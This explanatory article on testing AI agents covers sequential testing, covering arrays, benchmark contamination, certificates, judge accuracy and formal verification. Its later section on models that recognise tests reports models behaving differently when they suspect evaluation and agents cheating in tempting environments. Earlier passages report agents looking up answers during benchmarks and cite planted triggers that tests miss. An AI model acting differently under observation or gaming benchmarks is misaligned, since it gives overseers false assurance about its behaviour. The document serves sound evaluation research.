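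AgentAssay can save runs by checking after each one whether to continue, using a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the required success rate is 90 percent and the tester wants to detect a fall to 80 percent, with error limits of 5 percent for false alarms and 10 percent for missed falls. A running score starts at zero. Each successful run lowers it by ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118, and each failed run raises it by ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. The agent passes the test if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. Twenty successful runs at the start are enough to pass, while an agent that succeeds exactly 90 percent of the time needs about 54 runs on average. The method adapts only the number of repetitions, so the tasks stay fixed.

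Bhardwaj reports that stopping early reduced the number of runs per check from 100 to 22. But every agent in this experiment passed all its runs, which is an easy case for early stopping. There was also no fall in the pass rate for either method to detect.

Another method compares 14 features of each run, such as the tools used, the number of steps and the cost. Bhardwaj reports in one table that it detected 86 percent of behavioural changes, but gives the figure as 79 percent elsewhere in the paper. Experiments with planted faults were still in preparation, so these figures don't measure how often the method finds a real fault. The largest reported saving, 100 percent, comes from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that recordings of an old version can't show whether a new version is worse.

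### Training on a published suite

Once a fixed suite is public, a developer can train or tune an agent on it. In OpenAI's 2019 Procgen games, agents trained on a small set of levels often did much worse on new ones. Developers of language models may also train on the tests without knowing it, because the tests can be in the training data.

A model may score well on a fixed test because it has memorised the tasks. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 percent on an older coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but zero on DeepSWE, whose tasks were new. The new tasks were also harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old ones.

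By November, agents had become familiar with DeepSWE itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares results on 89 DeepSWE tasks with those on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of the same tasks and updates their tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 percent on the original tasks and 62.5 percent on the modified ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8 and 68.0 percent. Each agent had four attempts at each original task and two at each modified one. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, which could explain part of the drop. In a similar comparison, Zheng, Lin and colleagues report an average drop of 31.2 percent on variants of coding tasks.

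Stronger evidence comes from details that an agent couldn't have worked out from its task. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check the range of each of the four voices, but the instructions don't include these ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it wrote down what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so in 1 of 63. A language model judged which statements counted, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

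Test material can also enter a model before anyone builds an agent around it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models, which have had only their initial training, continue writing after they answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in the coding test HumanEval, including the reference solutions. Its average score across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 when the researchers gave no credit for reproduced questions, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

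An agent with internet access can find the answers during the test. Scale Labs changed the dataset of its coding benchmark, *SWE Atlas*, in July 2026 after models such as Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 started looking up published fixes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of contamination raises scores even on benchmarks that were clean when built.

Any errors in a fixed suite also recur each time it is run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 500-task benchmark subset that OpenAI stopped reporting in February 2026. Although 93 professional developers had screened the tasks, OpenAI later found flawed tests in 59.4 percent of the 138 it audited. Some tests rejected working solutions for lacking a detail that the task never mentioned. A better agent may fail such a test while one that has memorised the reference solution passes.

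Contamination is not inevitable. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) gave three agents one public case and one freshly generated case from each of 41 families of engineering problems. All three did at least as well on the fresh cases as on the public ones. Codex, for example, perfectly solved 38 of the 41 public cases and 40 of the 41 fresh ones. However, memorisation could not have raised scores this close to the maximum by much.

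Publishing a fixed test suite does not invalidate its coverage proof, but it can change what a pass means. If the suite contains every environment in the class, publishing it is safe because training on the suite is the same as training on the class. An m-complete suite is also safe to publish if the agent has at most m states, because such an agent can pass only by responding correctly to every input sequence. An agent that memorised the tests without learning the correct behaviour would need more than m states.

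Covering arrays don't have this protection. An agent trained on the six tests for ten yes/no settings might pass them all but fail in the other 1,018 environments. The array would then detect none of the agent's faults, even though they would involve every pair of values.

### Combining the methods

A tester can draw a suite at random, prove that it is complete and then freeze it. For ten yes/no settings, 35 random rows have at least a 99 percent chance of containing every pair of values. A computer can check all 180 pairs and draw again if any are missing. This works well for covering arrays and small classes of grids, where completeness is easy to verify. A randomly constructed checking sequence is very likely to be complete, but this may be hard to verify.

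The tester can also keep the suite secret and publish the proof. A simple way to do this with the six-test array is to toss a coin for each of the ten settings and, if it lands heads, swap 0 and 1 throughout that setting's column. Any two columns still contain all four combinations of values, so the new array has the same guarantee. The tester can publish the original array, the proof and the swapping rule, and keep only the coin tosses secret.

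Each of the 1,024 environments then has the same 6 in 1,024 chance of being in the suite, so a developer can't prepare for particular tests. But if one test leaks, only six sets of coin tosses could have produced it, so the tester should toss the coins again. Running the tests on a company's hosted model also sends them to that company. The method needs adjusting if some combinations are impossible, because a swap could turn a valid row into an impossible one.

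The tester should also be unable to change the suite after seeing the results. One safeguard is to publish a cryptographic hash of the suite before testing, which is a short code computed from the file. In practice, nobody can alter the file without changing its hash. An independent auditor can then recompute the hash, compare it with the published one, and run the coverage check.

A third approach combines a small guaranteed core with fresh random tests. The core ensures that every pair of settings occurs, while 300 fresh draws can put an upper bound on the failure rate in expected use. If the core and the fresh tests are similarly difficult, a much higher score on the core suggests that the agent has learned those particular tests. The tester needs about 120 runs of each kind to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a drop from 84 percent on the core to 68 percent on the fresh tests, assuming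 that the runs are independent.

Fresh tests can also reveal what the core leaves out. *Who Tests the Testers?* used up to 100 generated cases to look for unsafe tool use that rules derived from an existing benchmark didn't cover. More cases uncovered more unsafe patterns, but each increase added less than the last.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on the size of the class, the cost of a run and how serious a missed failure would be. The cost of a run varies widely. Bhardwaj's 7,605 short runs cost $227, about 3 cents each, while VentureBeat reports a median of $5.80 for GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE. The table applies these two prices to ten yes/no settings, with each fixed test run ten times.

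| Plan | What it covers | Runs | At 3 cents | At $5.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-test array | Every pair of values | 60 | $2 | $348 |
| 24-test array | Every combination of four values | 240 | $7 | $1,392 |
| Random draws | A sample of expected use | 300 | $9 | $1,740 |
| All environments | The whole class | 10,240 | $307 | $59,392 |

A fixed list is the best choice if the tester can run the agent in every environment of the class, because it leaves no gaps inside the bound and makes agents easy to compare. If the class is too large, the tester should run the strongest covering array that resources allow, then use what remains for fresh random tests. Adaptive tests are better when the tester is searching for a state or a fault and each response narrows the search. The tester can then add a test for any fault found this way to the fixed suite for later versions of the agent.

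A tester can decide whether to test another environment by comparing the cost of the runs with the expected cost of leaving it out. Ten runs at $5.80 each cost $58. If the environment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious fault that the other tests would miss, the runs are worthwhile when that fault would cost more than $580,000. The probability is usually a guess, but the tester can use it to estimate how large the harm must be to justify the runs.

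Random testing is a poor choice when even a very rare failure is unacceptable. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure, or $17.4 million at $5.80 each. It is usually cheaper to make the class of environments smaller, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete accounts, until the tester can afford to test every environment in it.

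## Reading the result of a completed suite

Suppose a tester runs the six-test array for ten yes/no settings on a customer-service agent, repeats each test 59 times and sees no failures. The tester can truthfully report that the agent passed with every pair of values. This doesn't show that the agent is safe with any customer, though someone deciding whether to deploy it may read the report that way. To prevent such misreadings, the tester can issue a certificate that states what happened in the tests and what else must be true for the result to hold.

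### What a certificate can state

The table gives possible wording for this agent.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent 3.2, with the model version of 14 October, temperature 1, and the prompt, tools and program in the attached file |
| Class | The 1,024 environments that ten listed yes/no settings can produce, each starting from the same disk image with the agent's memory empty |
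| Coverage | Every combination of values of any two settings occurred in at least one of six tests |
| Proof | A program found all 180 combinations in the run records |
| Runs | 59 of each test, 354 in total |
| Judgement | A run fails if the payment records show a refund that the written policy forbids |
| Result | No run failed |
| Assumptions | The settings determine everything else about the environment, every reset works, the runs are independent, the model stayed the same, and the developer didn't train the agent on these tests |

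A report of the result should state the class and the coverage in separate clauses, because the agent ran in only six of the 1,024 environments. Every pair of values occurred in those six, but it would be false to say the agent was "tested in all 1,024 environments."

A suite that tests the agent as a machine is complete only relative to a specification, a rule for deciding whether a system conforms to it, and a set of possible faulty systems (Petrenko, 2016, *Fault Model-Based Testing from State-Oriented Models*).

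The proof clause should make clear whether someone checked this particular suite or only proved that some suite of its size works. For some classes of faulty machines, a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions) can check the suite. Petrenko's method starts from a list of moves that might be wrong and how each might be wrong. The solver then looks for a faulty machine that passes every test, and if there is none, the suite is complete. For a car controller with 336 moves, the largest experiment allowed about 3.9 × 10^163 variants, needed 1,111 tests and took about 17 minutes. So few tests are enough because the guarantee covers only the listed faults.

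Testers should also set the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, someone who sees 57 passes in 59 runs can decide afterwards that 95 percent was good enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. In a combined score, a high rate of completed tasks could hide a few forbidden payments.

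### Agents that act at random

If an agent fails a test on 5 percent of runs, the tester needs at least 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Rarer failures take many more runs to detect.

| Failure rate | Runs of each test | Total for the six-test array | Total for all 1,024 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 84 | 14,336 |
| 5% | 59 | 354 | 60,416 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,794 | 306,176 |
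| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17,970 | 3,066,880 |

If each test is run 59 times and no run fails, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that every test has a failure rate below 5 percent. A test with a higher rate would have failed at least once in its 59 runs with a probability of over 95 percent. Finding every faulty test takes more runs. If 100 tests each fail on 5 percent of runs, each needs 148 runs for a 95 percent chance that all 100 fail at least once.

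Instead of using such percentages, the older theory of machine testing assumes some number of repeats, k, after which the tester has seen every response the system can give, as Petrenko explains. No number of runs guarantees this for a language-model agent, so the certificate has to state a failure rate and a confidence level.

The result also depends on how the tester counts a pass. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two standard measures: pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share that it solves in all k. A safety certificate needs pass^k, because an agent that makes one forbidden payment in five runs has not passed.

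Repeats are just as necessary when comparing two versions of an agent, because a tester who runs each version once can easily mistake random variation for an improvement. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for a 500-task coding benchmark in which detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and detecting an improvement of one point takes about 36.

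Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't necessarily make the agent repeatable. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change the model's output. Runs at the same quiet hour may therefore vary less than runs in normal use, so it is safer to spread the repeats over different times of day.

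An agent can also reach the same result by different routes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency of results separately from consistency of actions. Coverage of a state depends on how often the agent reached that state. If the agent opens a certain file in a third of its runs, it takes about 177 runs on average to observe 59 decisions made after opening it.

### Memory, updates and environments outside the class

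An agent that keeps notes can carry information from one test into the next. For example, it might note in the third test that refunds to a certain customer never go through, then refuse that customer a refund in the fourth because of the note. The tester can check for this by running a test alone on a fresh copy of the agent and seeing whether the result changes. If the agent behaves randomly, a single changed result proves little. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the pass rate from 95 to 85 percent, the tester needs about 140 runs of the test within the suite and another 140 alone.

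Starting every run with a fresh copy of the agent removes the problem during testing but not in later use, when the agent's notes build up. One solution is to treat possible notes as extra settings. Adding 20 notes, each present or absent, to the original ten settings raises the number of tests needed for pairwise coverage from six to eight. But the tester has to think of the notes in advance, and the agent may write different ones.

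**Updates** are harder to notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name. OpenAI's interface provides a fingerprint, a short code that helps users track such changes, and the tester can record it with every run. A tester who has the model's files can put a hash of them in the certificate, along with hashes of the prompt and the surrounding program.

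After any change to the agent, the certificate applies only to the old version. Rerunning a few tests may reveal a new fault, but it doesn't give full coverage of the new version, because each of the six tests contains only 45 of the 180 combinations of two values.

The deployed environment may also lie outside the tested class. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and tried out internally. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Even if the earlier tests had covered their own class perfectly, they would have missed these failures.

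As a simple precaution, a program can check each new environment against the definition of the class before the agent starts work. If a shop adds a payment method that none of the ten settings describes, the program can block the agent or alert a person. Some violations show up only while the agent is working. A robot certified for buildings of up to ten rooms can detect that a building is outside the class when it enters an eleventh distinct room, but it can't rule out an eleventh room before then.

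### Reaching a state without judging the behaviour

A true coverage claim is of little use if the judge misses failures. If the refund suite's judge checked only whether each conversation ended normally, an agent that paid every refund twice would pass.

To find this out, the tester gives the judge, which may be a program, a person or another model, records of runs that contain known failures and counts how many it catches. If it catches 80 percent, an agent that fails on 5 percent of runs produces a recorded failure on only 4 percent, and the tester needs 74 runs instead of 59. If it catches 50 percent, the tester needs 119. These numbers assume that the judge misses failures at random. If it never notices double payments, for example because it reads only the conversation, more runs won't reveal them.

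False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly fails 1 percent of good runs, a perfect agent has only about a 3 percent chance of completing all 354 without a recorded failure. Testers therefore need a procedure for reviewing recorded failures, which they should set before the runs. If the judge also misses some failures, reviewing only the recorded ones makes the agent look better than it is.

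### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that even a suite with good coverage does not show whether the model would make the same decision in real use. A model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour to match what it infers the tester wants.

In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations from records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases.

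The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for an attack. The researchers caution that the test cases and real cases match only roughly. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they would fail.

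Other evidence points in the opposite direction. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a quick experiment in an environment that tempts agents to cheat. Telling the agent, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the result very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. A tester therefore can't correct a score by a standard amount, or even assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

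Many models can now recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time, and the strongest 89 percent. These models were asked to make the distinction, and a model may not consider it unprompted. Covering arrays could make tests easier to recognise, because they deliberately combine conditions that rarely occur together.

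To interpret a certificate, testers need to know how much suspecting a test improves or worsens a model's behaviour, as well as how often the model suspects one. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of this effect. In 43 percent of audit records, readings of the model's internal state suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. Testers can estimate the effect by running the same cases with and without an obvious sign of a test, and by comparing the results with real use.

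More realistic tests may also help. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for categories of behaviour whose rates changed substantially, this method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of challenging prompts. But past conversations contain only situations that arose, so they don't guarantee coverage. Inconsistent responses from simulated tools can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

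Sometimes the right decision is to issue no certificate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Cryptographic work shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find certain triggers for misbehaviour planted in a model.

### What formal verification adds

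Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a property for every input in a given range. It needs access to the system's internals, such as a program's source code or a neural network's weights.

Suppose a small network reads a distance x between 0 and 1 and computes a safety margin,

0.3 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The tester wants to prove that the margin is never negative. Over the whole range, the second term is at least 0 and the third is at most 0.5, which gives a lower limit of −0.2. This limit is too low to prove the claim because it combines two extremes that can't occur together. The verifier therefore splits the range in half. For x up to 0.5, the third term is zero, so the margin is at least 0.3. For larger x, the second term is at least 0.5 and the third is at most 0.5, so the margin is again at least 0.3. These two calculations cover infinitely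 many inputs, and the verifier doesn't have to assume a limit on how quickly the margin changes between tested points.

Verifying a network is difficult because there are so many cases. Each max(0, ...) unit can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Verifiers can rule out most of these in groups, but Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. Their tool, Reluplex, verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later tools have verified properties of some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for small changes to a given picture. Large language models have billions of parameters, and an agent makes many decisions in a row, each depending on earlier text. There seems to be no comparable proof for such an agent's behaviour over a whole task.

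A proof also needs an exact statement of the property. "The braking signal is positive whenever the obstacle is less than two metres away" is precise enough, but "the agent doesn't mislead customers" isn't.

For a language-model agent, it is therefore more practical to verify the ordinary program that carries out its actions. Suppose every refund must pass through a payment program, and a proof shows that this program rejects any refund over $500 that lacks a manager's approval. The limit then holds even if the model acts at random, recognises a test or receives an update, as long as the payment program stays the same and the agent cannot pay another way or forge an approval. The proof doesn't show that the agent handles a $400 refund correctly, so the tester still needs the suite for that.

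### Auditing a claim about a robot

Suppose a company states that "we ran our robot agent in every building of up to ten rooms in which each room has three two-way doors". An auditor can start by counting the buildings. Each door belongs to two rooms, so a nine-room building would need 13.5 doors, and no building in the class can have an odd number of rooms unless a door leads outside. If every door joins two different rooms and no two rooms share more than one door, there are 27 connected layouts: one with four rooms, two with six, five with eight and 19 with ten. If the company also allows several doors between the same two rooms, and doors that lead back into the same room, there are 483.

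These totals ignore the order of the doors. A robot may behave differently when the correct door is on its left rather than its right, and each room's three doors can be ordered in six ways. Counting every numbering of the doors and every starting room gives the 17 billion cases mentioned earlier.

The auditor next checks the script's length. The earlier existence proof gave 61,800 steps because its count also allowed for one-way passages. For 17.1 billion cases, the same argument needs only 34 blocks of 600 random steps, because 2^34 is about 17.2 billion. Some script of 20,400 steps therefore works for the whole class. The auditor can run the five-hour check described earlier to find out whether the company's own script also works.

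The auditor should then ask whether all the doors open from both sides. Suppose one door between rooms A and B opens only from A, and a robot trying it from B stays where it is. Four moves now lead into B and only two into A, so the moves are no longer balanced and the proof fails. In 18 of the 19 ten-room layouts, the robot can still reach every room by another route. The script may still work, but the company has to check up to 30 times as many cases, which takes about six days. The remaining layout has two groups of five rooms joined by a single door. If that door opens from only one side, a robot that starts on the other side can never cross, whatever the script. With enough one-way doors, the class can also include combination locks.

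The company can't say the agent was exercised if the script determined every move, even if the script was perfect. If the agent chose its own moves, the theorem about scripts doesn't apply, and only the run records can show which rooms it visited. In a simulator, the company can skip the script by placing the robot in each room and letting the agent take over there.

The number of runs depends heavily on what the company counts as a building. The 27 layouts have 246 rooms in total, so 59 runs from each room make 14,514 runs, which take about four hours at one run per second. Covering every numbering of the doors would take about 10^12 runs, or about 32,000 years at the same speed.

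Suppose the company made the 14,514 runs, with the agent in control for 40 steps each time, and recorded no collisions. It could then assert the following:

"In our simulator, version 4 of the agent took control in every room of all 27 connected layouts with up to ten rooms and exactly three two-way doors per room, where every door joins two different rooms and no two rooms share more than one door. We numbered the doors in only one way for each layout. The agent had no collisions in 59 runs of 40 steps from each room. If the runs were independent and our collision detector missed nothing, we are 95 percent confident that the chance of a collision within 40 steps was below 5 percent from every one of these rooms."
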